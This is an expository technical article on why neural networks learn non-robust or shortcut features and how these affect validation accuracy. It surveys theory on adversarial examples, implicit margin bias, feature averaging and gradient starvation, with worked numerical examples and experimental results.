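# Non-robust features in networks trained by gradient descent, and why they can fail on validation data

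## What the claim says and what counts as failure on validation data

A non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps a neural network predict the correct label, but that a very small, deliberately chosen change to the input can remove or reverse. In photographs, such patterns tend to be faint, fine-grained textures that people do not notice. Networks readily learn them in ordinary training. A non-robust feature in the strict sense also helps predict labels in new data, provided that the new data come from the same source as the training data. A common explanation of disappointing results on new data is that the network fitted its training data with brittle patterns that did not hold in the new data, so accuracy fell, sometimes so far that the data seemed to contain nothing to learn. Much of this explanation is right, but if the patterns are non-robust features in the strict sense, they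 cannot have failed to hold in new data from the same source.

The idea goes back to 2013, when researchers found that a barely perceptible change to an image, computed to raise a network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change often fooled other networks too, so the effect was hard to attribute to an accident of one training run. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Many researchers thought they were aberrations caused by high-dimensional geometry or statistical flukes in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the perturbations alter patterns that do predict the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped adversarial examples with other failures in which a network does well on a test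 by using a rule that nobody intended.

### Training, validation and features

A neural network uses a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a label y from an input x. A loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient, which describes how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

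*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) describes the aim as a low expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution D that examples come from. D is unknown, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample of N examples. The difference between the two risks is the generalisation gap. A validation set, made up of examples kept out of training, gives an estimate of this gap.

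In same-distribution validation, the held-out examples follow the same distribution as the training examples, as when someone shuffles one hospital's X-rays and sets a fifth of them aside. In shifted validation, the held-out examples follow a different distribution, as when they come from another hospital. In either case, failure means accuracy on the held-out examples is far below accuracy on the training examples. Held-out accuracy may fall to chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input (50% for two equally common labels), or well below it.

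### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues supplied the definitions that most later work uses. They take the case of two labels, +1 and −1, and call any function f from inputs to real numbers a feature; one such function could return how furry an image is. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over D. The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label. The condition therefore requires agreement on balance and leaves room for individual examples that disagree.

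For robustness they bring in an adversary, who may add to each input a perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ(x). For images the set usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than some small amount; Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, use the common limit of 4/255 of the brightness range. A useful feature is robust if

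E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A feature is non-robust if it is useful but fails this second condition even with γ = 0. The worst allowed perturbation then makes its average agreement with the label negative, so on balance the feature indicates the wrong label.

Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. If Δ contains rotations instead of small pixel changes, different features count as robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that the right set depends on the domain. The definition also admits some odd features, such as the sum of furriness and a quantity that is unrelated to the label but that a tiny perturbation can change greatly. This sum can be useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but reply that the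 networks trained in their experiments would not have generalised if all useful non-robust features were of this kind.

Ordinary training does not separate the two kinds. The loss falls whenever the network puts weight on a useful feature, fragile or not. Adversarial training separates them by changing the objective:

minimise over the weights w: E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y; w) ],

where L is the loss and, in practice, E is the average over the training examples. Each round has an inner step, a search for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer step, an adjustment of the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Weight on a non-robust feature makes the inner maximum large, so the outer step tends to take that weight away. In what follows, a standard network is the product of ordinary training and a robust network the product of adversarial training.

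These definitions are hard to reconcile with the claim that non-robust features cause poor validation results. Usefulness is an average over D, and same-distribution validation examples are fresh draws from D. Over m such examples, the average of y · f(x) falls within roughly 1/√m of its true value, or about 0.03 for a thousand examples. A feature whose usefulness is well above that will also be useful on the validation data. Those data aren't adversarially perturbed, so the feature's fragility doesn't hurt validation results. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels matched only the non-robust features, and these networks did far better than chance on ordinary test images. If a network does badly on same-distribution validation data, the cause must therefore be something other than the non-robustness of its features.

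### Three routes to failure

The network may have fitted sample-specific patterns, which match the labels in the training sample by accident. Geirhos and colleagues call them overfitting features. Such a pattern has a usefulness of zero over D, so it was never a non-robust feature in the strict sense, and accuracy falls even when the validation data come from the same source. The two are easy to confuse because both can consist of faint regularities spread over many input values, and Tsipras and colleagues note that noise alone can produce brittle features in a finite sample. They also found that adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary test data when there were few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many. They interpret the gain as the effect of a kind of data augmentation. The gain would also be expected if, in a small sample,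 many of the faint patterns that adversarial training suppresses are accidental. Accidental fitting can be extensive, since large networks can fit even labels assigned at random.

A feature is instead a shortcut when its correlation with the label was real in the training source but is weaker, absent or reversed in the validation source. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to random guessing on images where position was not linked to shape. It had learned location, which predicted the label as well as shape did in the training data, and nothing in those data showed that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues conclude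 that such a network has learned and generalised, but not in the intended way.

This also happens in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's rate of the disease. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, sort shortcuts by origin. Some correlations exist in the world, such as water birds mostly appearing in front of water. Others come from how the data was gathered, as when only the pictures of water birds carry a photographer's signature. The signature is useless once the pictures come from someone else, whereas a water background will still help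 in most new collections and mislead only on occasional images, such as a duck in a field. Networks learn both kinds because a set of images and labels does not specify how to solve the task, and because the shortcut is often easier to learn, or less noisy, than the intended feature. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) distinguishes features that cause the label, which stay predictive when conditions change, from non-causal shortcuts, which do not.

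Being a shortcut and being non-robust are separate properties. Grass behind a cow is a shortcut, but it is robust because changing each pixel by a few brightness levels doesn't remove it. A faint texture that an adversary could flip is non-robust, but it may be present in scans from every hospital. Mouton and colleagues caution that sensitivity to adversarial perturbations does not by itself imply sensitivity to other shifts, and they tested whether the two go together. On a set of retinal scans in four classes, a standard network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the separate classes) fell from 82.90% to 27.72% when the test images were blurry, noisy or otherwise corrupted. Guessing would give 25%. A robust network's balanced accuracy fell only from 72.60% to 60.90%. Robust networks held up best on four of the five data sets, all except chest X-rays for pneumonia. This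 is decent evidence that the two kinds of fragility often coincide in medical images, but the corruptions were artificial, and adversarial training may change more about a network than its reliance on non-robust features.

Failures can also occur when the validation data come from the same source as the training data. Because usefulness is an average, a useful feature can still favour the wrong label on some inputs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such inputs by comparing a standard network with a robust one of the same design on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The robust network alone was right on 2,140 unaltered images (4.28%), compared with 5,002 (10.00%) for the standard network. So non-robust features seem to help more often than they hurt, as expected of useful features, and to do harm on a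 minority of images. The counts alone do not prove that non-robust features are to blame, because any two networks disagree on some images. Zhang and colleagues therefore filtered the fine detail out of the 2,140 images, and the standard network then classified up to 31.8% of them correctly. This also suggests that non-robust features caused the errors, but the images were chosen because the network got them wrong, so its accuracy could only rise from 0%.

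Errors of this last kind cannot reduce accuracy on a whole same-distribution validation set to chance if the network's decisions depend on a strongly useful feature. But they can dominate a validation set of deliberately chosen hard cases. For example, ImageNet-A, which Geirhos and colleagues list among their recommended tests, consists of natural images that several leading networks of the time consistently got wrong.

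### One strong coordinate and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues devised an artificial task in which accuracies are easy to calculate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong coordinate, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise, and d weak coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. This has since become a common way to picture the subject. For example, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data with a few strong robust features and a larger number of weak non-robust ones, and acknowledges that this is an approximation.

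With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all the weak coordinates leaves the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is therefore right with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is right 95% of the time.

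Both features are useful. Scaled to unit variance, the average has a usefulness of about 0.95, and the strong coordinate has 0.90. If an adversary can move every coordinate by up to 0.06, or 2η, the strong coordinate's usefulness falls only to 0.84. But the mean of each weak coordinate goes from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the usefulness of the average becomes −0.95. The average is therefore non-robust, even though the perturbation that reverses it is tiny compared with the weak coordinates' standard deviation of 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of at most δ on ordinary data has an accuracy of at most 19δ against this adversary. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

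The averaging classifier still scores 99.87% on validation data from the same distribution. It fails only when the source changes. If the weak coordinates in the new source have mean 0 for both labels, their average scatters around zero and the classifier is right half the time. If the new source reverses their means to −0.03y, accuracy is Φ(−3) = 0.13%. The strong coordinate agrees with the label 95% of the time in all three cases.

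| Classifier | Same source | Weak means removed | Weak means reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 50% | 0.13% |
| All coordinates, after one gradient step | 99.94% | 61% | 0.33% |

The last row is there because the averaging classifier is an extreme case that puts no weight on the strong coordinate. One step of gradient descent on a linear classifier, starting from zero weights and with ample data, gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its correlation with the label, which is 0.90 for the strong coordinate and 0.03 for each weak one. The strong coordinate has thirty times the weight of any other but still makes little difference, because the weak contributions add up to 9 on average against its 0.9. Removing the means of the weak coordinates leaves this classifier at 61% accuracy, above chance but far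 below the achievable 95%.

An accuracy of 0.13% is informative, because guessing would never produce it and flipping every answer would give a nearly perfect classifier. An accuracy of 50% is more misleading, because data with nothing to learn give the same result. If we drop the strong coordinate, make the other 10,000 pure noise, and train on 1,000 examples, a noise coordinate has an accidental correlation with the label of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, which is as large as the weak coordinates' genuine correlation of 0.03. One gradient step weights the coordinates by these accidental correlations, and the resulting classifier gets about 99.9% of its training examples right and 50% of new ones. The averaging classifier has almost the same two accuracies when the weak means are removed. No method could have done better on new examples of the noise data, but on the shifted data the strong coordinate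 alone, which the classifier left unused, would have given 95%.

### Two meanings of "no signal"

Saying that a network had no signal to learn from can mean either that the inputs carry no information about the label or that the information is present but does not reach the weights through the gradient. The noise data above lack signal in the first sense, so every method performs at chance on new examples.

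*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives a clear example of missing gradient signal. The input is a string of d zeros and ones. The experimenters pick a subset of the positions at random, and the label is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The input completely determines the label, and the network they trained, with one hidden layer of 10d units, can represent the rule exactly. Yet training made less progress as d grew, and at around d = 30 accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

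The reason is the number of candidate rules. There are 2^d subsets, over a billion at d = 30, and any two of them produce labels that are uncorrelated over random inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that, at a given setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across hidden subsets is at most G²/2^d, where G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is the right one, and following it brings the network no closer to the rule. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help. A suitable network can learn the rule when the subset is known in advance, as when the rule is the parity of all positions.

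When a network learns brittle features, the loss falls and training accuracy rises. The problem is which pattern the weights encode. A validation accuracy of 50% is consistent with missing label signal, missing gradient signal, or a brittle feature that failed to carry over. Training accuracy helps identify the parity problem if every step uses fresh examples, because training accuracy on that problem then stays at chance too. It is much less informative with a small, fixed training set, since a large network may memorise the examples and reach high training accuracy in any of the three cases.

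## Proofs that training can end at a brittle solution when a robust one exists

For some kinds of data, gradient descent provably ends at a brittle network even though a robust network also fits every training example. A trade-off between robustness and accuracy therefore can't fully explain brittleness. There was such a trade-off in the artificial task with one strong and ten thousand weak coordinates, where the brittle classifier was 99.87% accurate and the robust one 95%.

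### Implicit bias towards a large margin

A large network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, and the training algorithm, not the loss alone, determines which one it learns. Researchers call the algorithm's tendency towards some solutions over others its implicit bias.

For one family of networks this bias has a fairly exact description. The family includes two-layer ReLU networks, which compute

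N(x) = Σ_j v_j · max(0, w_j·x + b_j).

Each term of the sum is a neuron. It outputs zero until its input, w_j·x + b_j, becomes positive, and the sign of v_j determines which label it pushes the output towards. The predicted label is the sign of N(x). The margin of an example, y·N(x), is positive if the prediction is right and grows as N(x) moves further in the direction of the correct label.

Suppose training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), a standard choice for two labels. This loss never quite reaches zero. Once the network gets every training example right, scaling up all the weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their proportions settle down. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the proportions approach those of a stationary point of the following problem:

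minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i · N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ stands for all the weights and biases together and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Solving it means finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions), but it need not be a minimum.

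For a linear classifier, this favors robustness, because the largest margin for weights of a given size puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. In a network with a hidden layer, the output margin can be large even when the boundary is close to a training example.

### Nearly orthogonal points

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes a case where training ends at a network much less robust than another that exists. The m training examples lie on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. Any two examples are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product that is small compared with d. The paper measures perturbations by their Euclidean length, not by the largest change to any one coordinate. No two points on the sphere are more than 2√d apart, so a perturbation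 of order √d can always turn an example into one with the other label, and no network can be robust to perturbations of a larger order.

A network with one neuron per example is robust to small perturbations. Neuron j has weights proportional to its example x_j and a large negative bias, so its input is 1 at x_j and at most −1 at every other example. A small perturbation of x_j cannot activate any other neuron, so it cannot change the network's answer.

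The simplest version has d examples, each with a single non-zero coordinate equal to √d, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. The robust network has weights 2x_j/d and biases of −1. Vardi and colleagues compare it with a second network that has weights x_j/d and no biases. Both give every example a margin of 1, but the second has about half the total squared weight, so margin maximisation favours it.

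With d = 10,000, no perturbation shorter than 50 can flip the robust network's answer. In the second network, each neuron is exactly at its threshold on every example except its own, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can activate it. Suppose 0.04 is added to each of the 5,000 coordinates of a positive example that belong to negative examples. Each negative neuron then contributes only −0.0004, but these contributions add up, as with the ten thousand weak coordinates, to −2, and the output goes from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2.8, while the input has length 100.

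The second network is hand-made, but every stationary point of the margin problem has the same weakness. Let p be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. Suppose that m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and that each label accounts for at least a fraction c of the examples. Then there is a single vector

z = η · Σ_i y_i x_i, with η > 0,

that fools the network on the whole training set. Subtracting z from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, gives an output with the wrong sign. The length of z is at most of order √(d/m)/c. Neither the number of neurons nor the starting weights matter, and the direction of z depends only on the training data. The same vector therefore fools every network that gradient flow could reach, which fits the old observation that adversarial perturbations often carry over from one network to another.

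The proof starts from what the first-order conditions say about the weights. At a stationary point, the weights of each neuron are a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it:

w_j = Σ_i λ_i · y_i · v_j · s_ij · x_i,

where s_ij is 1 if example i activates neuron j and 0 if it doesn't (anything in between at the threshold), and λ_i ≥ 0. Because z contains every training example and the examples barely overlap, each term of this sum pushes w_j·z in the same direction. Every neuron that favours +1 therefore points along z to some extent, and every neuron that favours −1 points against it.

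Vardi and colleagues first show that all the examples have a margin of exactly 1. They then move a positive example along −z, which raises the inputs of all the negative neurons and does not raise those of the positive neurons. Some negative neurons may start below their thresholds, where a rise has no effect on the output. The first-order conditions limit how far below the threshold they can start, so the first part of the perturbation brings them all up to it. The rest lowers the output from 1 to −1 or below. The negative neurons' weights must be large enough for this, because otherwise the negative examples could not have a margin of 1.

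For d = 10,000 and m = 3,000, √(d/m) is 1.8 and √d is 100, but "of order" leaves out a constant factor. The last line of the proof bounds the length of z by 18√2·√(d/m)/c, which for balanced labels is about 93, nearly the length of the inputs. This bound is loose: if the points are exactly orthogonal, the step sizes used in the proof give a perturbation of length 8.9, while the robust network on the same points withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. So there is a gap at this size, but it is much smaller than the formula suggests.

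The restriction on m is more serious. With 3,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, no inner product between two examples may exceed about 0.11, whereas two random points on the sphere typically have an inner product of about 100. Even if the largest inner product were only 100, the theorem would allow just 33 examples. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version for training sets of any size, but it limits the number of examples that lie exactly at the margin, and it's hard to know in advance when that limit will hold.

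Their experiments suggest that the restriction is an artefact of the proof. They trained networks on random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as d^1.5 examples, until the loss was below 10^(−30). At least 92% of the examples ended up at or near the smallest margin, and a single vector much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those. Varying the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

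The labels in these experiments were chosen by coin flip, so the networks could only memorise them, and the vector z was a sample-specific pattern rather than a non-robust feature in the strict sense. The theorem assumes nothing about where the labels come from, so it applies whether a network has learned something or only memorised its labels. Therefore, if a small perturbation makes a network misclassify its training data, that doesn't indicate how well the network will do on validation data.

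### Clusters, where the trained network also generalises

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues) applies the argument to new points instead of training points. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres μ_1, …, μ_k of length √d, and all the examples in a cluster share a label. The training set needs about k·(ln d)² examples, enough to cover every cluster, and can have far more than d.

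For large enough d, they prove that with high probability every stationary point of the margin problem classifies almost all new examples correctly. They also prove that a single vector proportional to Σ_j y_j μ_j, of length at most order √(d/k)/c, flips the predicted label of almost all new examples, where c is now the fraction of clusters with the less common label. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8. A finite sample is also enough for robustness if the clusters are tight, because a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example then classifies new examples correctly, and fooling it takes a perturbation of order √d.

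In this setting the brittle direction is a non-robust feature in the strict sense, as long as the allowed perturbations include ones of that length. Σ_j y_j μ_j·x has the same sign as the label on almost every new example, but a comparatively short perturbation reverses that sign. Frei and colleagues also prove that the network has high accuracy on same-distribution validation data. This result depends on the clusters being well separated. If the signal is too weak relative to the noise, a ReLU network can fit its training data and still fail on new examples.

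The theorem concerns very high dimensions. At d = 10,000, with exactly orthogonal centres and a within-cluster standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, its conditions allow at most 26 clusters. Ignoring constant factors, √(d/k) is then about 20, which exceeds the 12.5 guaranteed for the robust network. For data of ordinary size, the mechanism is more informative than the bounds.

### Averaging the clusters, and two ways to prevent it

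The solution is brittle because the network combines clusters that it could have kept separate. When the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal, gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network provably drives each hidden neuron towards an average of cluster centres, an effect known as feature averaging. With only two labels to predict, the network can classify correctly without distinguishing clusters that share a label. If the labels instead identify individual clusters, an average of several centres is no longer enough to predict them, and a two-layer network trained on these labels can reach the best possible robustness, even if its outputs are then used only to decide between the original two classes.

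Another remedy is to change the neurons. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider neurons that raise their output to a power p, then divide it by the length of their weight vector raised to the power p − 1. With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron without a bias. Increasing p weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weight vector.

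Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 for each label, with orthogonal centres of length 1. An averaging classifier has one neuron for the sum of the positive centres and one for the sum of the negative centres. It is accurate on clean data, but a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√100 = 0.1 can flip its prediction. A classifier with one neuron per centre and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of length up to nearly √2/2 ≈ 0.71. That is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could do better.

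Keeping the clusters apart isn't enough by itself. Suppose a positive example is moved by 0.2 in the brittle direction. With p = 1, each of the 50 negative neurons outputs 0.02, and their total of 1.00 outweighs the positive neuron's 0.98. With p = 3, each outputs 0.000008, and their total is only 0.0004, against 0.94 from the positive neuron. The higher power keeps many small outputs from adding up, as the large negative biases did in the robust networks of Vardi and Frei.

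Min and Vidal prove these robustness results for classifiers that they construct by hand. In the 2024 paper, they conjecture that gradient flow finds the averaging classifier when p = 1 and the robust one when p is at least 3 but not too large, and they support this with partial theory and experiments. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal proved in a 2025 paper that gradient flow does learn robust classifiers with these neurons on clustered data. So the brittleness in Frei's setting comes from combining gradient-based training with ordinary ReLU neurons and coarse labels, and gradient-based training on such data can avoid it.

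### When new data move along the brittle direction

This brittleness does not lower accuracy on ordinary validation data from the same source. Accuracy would fall only if the new data differed from the training data along the brittle direction, and most changes hardly shift the data that way. For example, suppose the averaging classifier has 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, and each input receives random noise of length 1, the same length as the cluster centres. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along any given direction. Changing the classifier's answer takes a shift of 0.1 along one particular direction, which is ten standard deviations, so the noise almost never changes it.

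A systematic shift, however, can reduce accuracy to chance. Suppose the new data come from an instrument whose slightly different calibration adds the same vector to every input, and that this vector has length 0.12 and lies along the brittle direction. Positive examples then move further from the boundary, while negative examples cross it. The classifier labels every input +1, so its accuracy is 50%. An adversary could bring accuracy close to zero by shifting the two classes in opposite directions, but a constant offset moves both classes the same way. The resulting chance-level accuracy can make it seem that there was nothing to learn.

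The data has barely changed, however, and the classifier with one neuron per centre and p = 3 still gets almost every example right. Even the averaging classifier would work again with a different threshold, since its output is now about 1.6 for positive examples and 0.2 for negative ones.

Erasing the brittle direction from the new data also reduces accuracy to chance, as removing the weak means did in the earlier task, although it changes each input by only about 0.1. The theorems don't show that either change of source is likely, and how often real data shift in these ways has to be measured.

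### What happens before the limit

Stationary points of the margin problem describe networks after unlimited training, but not how long a network takes to get near one. Smorodinsky and colleagues worked out that time for about the smallest possible example, which has two neurons and two training points, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. The ideal boundary lies at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Once the loss is small enough that both points must be on the correct side, gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent approach this boundary, so the limit is robust.

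For almost every starting point, the shortfall from the ideal distance after t steps of gradient descent shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln(t). The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator tends to a constant that depends on the initial weights and whose denominator grows like ln(t). For example, if the two neurons start with weights of 2.85 and −0.25 and no biases, and the step size is 0.1, the boundary starts at 0. According to the update rules, it drifts to about 0.21 within 300 steps and is still at about 0.10 after a million steps and 0.05 after a trillion.

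A boundary at 0.10 is still 0.90 from the nearer training point, so this network is hardly brittle. The result matters more as a warning that even when gradient flow provably converges to a robust network in the limit, a network trained for a realistic time may not have reached that solution. Proofs of brittleness may have the same limitation. Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate to push the loss below 10^(−30), far lower than the loss at which most people would stop training.

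Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, avoid the problem by following the weights through a finite number of steps. Their inputs consist of many patches, like the small squares of an image. Each class has a robust feature that is strong but appears in few patches, such as the ear of a cat, and a non-robust feature that is weak but appears in many, such as the texture of its fur. The network slides the same small filters over every patch. Let A be how strongly a filter responds to the robust feature of its class and B how strongly it responds to the non-robust one. Early in training, with the activation function they focus on,

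A grows in proportion to A² · Σ α³, and B grows in proportion to B² · Σ β³,

where α and β are the strengths of the two features in the patches that contain them, and each sum runs over those patches. Because the growth of each quantity depends on its own square, a small lead turns into a large one. Li and Li assume that the sum for the non-robust feature is much the larger, so B becomes large while A is still close to its starting value. By then the network fits the training data, the errors that drive learning have almost vanished, and A stops growing, an effect that other work calls gradient starvation. The trained network is almost perfect on new data from the same source and almost always wrong under a perturbation that replaces the weak feature of the true class with that of another.

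The result depends on the assumption about the two sums. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch held a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches held a non-robust feature of strength 1, which gives sums of 8 and 15, and the network learned the non-robust feature. If the robust feature had had strength 3, its sum would have been 27, and by the same equations the network would have learned it instead. When the robust feature is ten times as strong, the network learns the non-robust one only if it appears in more than a thousand times as many patches. Texture covers much more of a photograph than ears do, but it is hard to tell from the theory whether the difference is large enough. Li and Li also tracked training on three standard image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and found that standard networks learned mainly non-robust features there too. This supports the conclusion but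 does not test the assumption directly.

Li and Li also prove that adversarial training reverses the outcome. The perturbation limit in their model is large enough to cancel the weak, non-robust feature in every patch but not the strong, robust one. At first the network still learns mostly the non-robust feature, because its responses are too small for the attack to have much effect. Once B is large enough, the attack cancels the non-robust feature, B stops growing, and A overtakes it. In their simulation, this switch came at around epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when accuracy on ordinary test data was already perfect but accuracy under attack was still zero. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li explained adversarial training as "feature purification", in which it clears small, dense mixtures of features out of the hidden weights.

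## How the course of training favours brittle features

In Li and Li's model, the robust feature stopped growing because the network already fitted its training data with another feature. The same can happen in any training with the logistic loss, because an example influences the weights less once the network classifies it confidently. This drop in influence starts early in training, long before the weights approach a stationary point of the margin problem.

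### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss of an example with margin m falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) as m increases. In a linear classifier, raising the weight w_j on feature f_j by one unit raises the margin of example i by y_i · f_j(x_i). Gradient descent therefore makes w_j grow in proportion to

the average over the training examples of y_i · f_j(x_i) / (1 + e^(m_i)).

Without the denominator, this expression would be the feature's usefulness on the training sample. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is 0.5 at the start, when every margin is 0. Once an easy feature has raised the margin m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. A second feature then receives almost no gradient, although the data contain it just as before.

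Suppose y · f_1 = 3 and y · f_2 = 1 on every example, and gradient flow starts from zero weights. When the margin reaches 5, f_1 contributes 4.5 and f_2 only 0.5. Without f_1 in the data, f_2 would have contributed 2.6 after the same training time. If f_1 has the opposite sign in data from a new source, the margins become −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 and every prediction is wrong, although f_2 alone would still predict every label correctly.

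The brittle feature f_1, not the labels, causes this loss of gradient signal. In the parity problem, the gradient carried almost no information about the rule at any point. Here the gradient carries information about f_2 at first, but this signal shrinks as the network succeeds with f_1. Removing f_1 from the training data would restore the signal.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for features that differ in frequency: one that appears in every example slows the learning of one that appears in only some. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They analyse very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of the weights, and split the output into components, each with a strength s and a final response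 z. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz_2 / d(s_1²) < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two features when the first is stronger and the examples mix the two slightly.

They also show the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. The network learned to separate two classes of points in the plane with a curved boundary that followed the shape of the classes. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

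Gradient starvation need not hurt performance on validation data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, because a useful dominant feature still works there. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the weaker features even protects the network from overfitting.

### A penalty on large outputs

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs:

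loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) · N(x)².

Without the penalty, a larger margin always lowers the loss, but with λ = 0.01 the best margin for a single example is about 3.4. In the analysis of wide networks, the penalty also removes the terms through which a strong feature holds back a weak one.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, on coloured handwritten digits and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The digit task is to tell whether a digit is 5 or higher, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training images show blond men.

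| Test | Standard network | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially perturbed images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Digits with colour mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, all images | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, as expected if starvation does little harm on data from the same source. A network trained on grey digits, which had no colour to use, scored 73.0% on the digit task, so the penalty recovered most of the attainable accuracy. The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. On images with colour but no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the network trained without the penalty, but it was less confident, and a digit's shape could outweigh its colour.

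These gains probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. The digit experiment used the test environment to choose its settings, CelebA needed four separately tuned settings, and accuracy under a single attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation.

The explanation is also incomplete. In the example with f_1 and f_2, the penalty would stop training at a smaller margin, but the features' contributions would stay at 9 to 1 because they affect every example in the same proportion. The penalty can favour the second feature only if the first predicts some examples' labels better than others.

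### Why a network uses a shortcut that it does not need

In the coloured digits, colour matched the noisy training labels more often than shape did, so a network that used colour had a lower loss. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why networks also use shortcuts when the intended feature predicts every label. They studied linear classifiers on tasks designed to be easy, in which a simple linear rule on the intended features is always right. The shortcut is a single extra coordinate that takes the value B or −B. It agrees with the label with probability p, which is less than 1, and is otherwise unrelated to the intended features.

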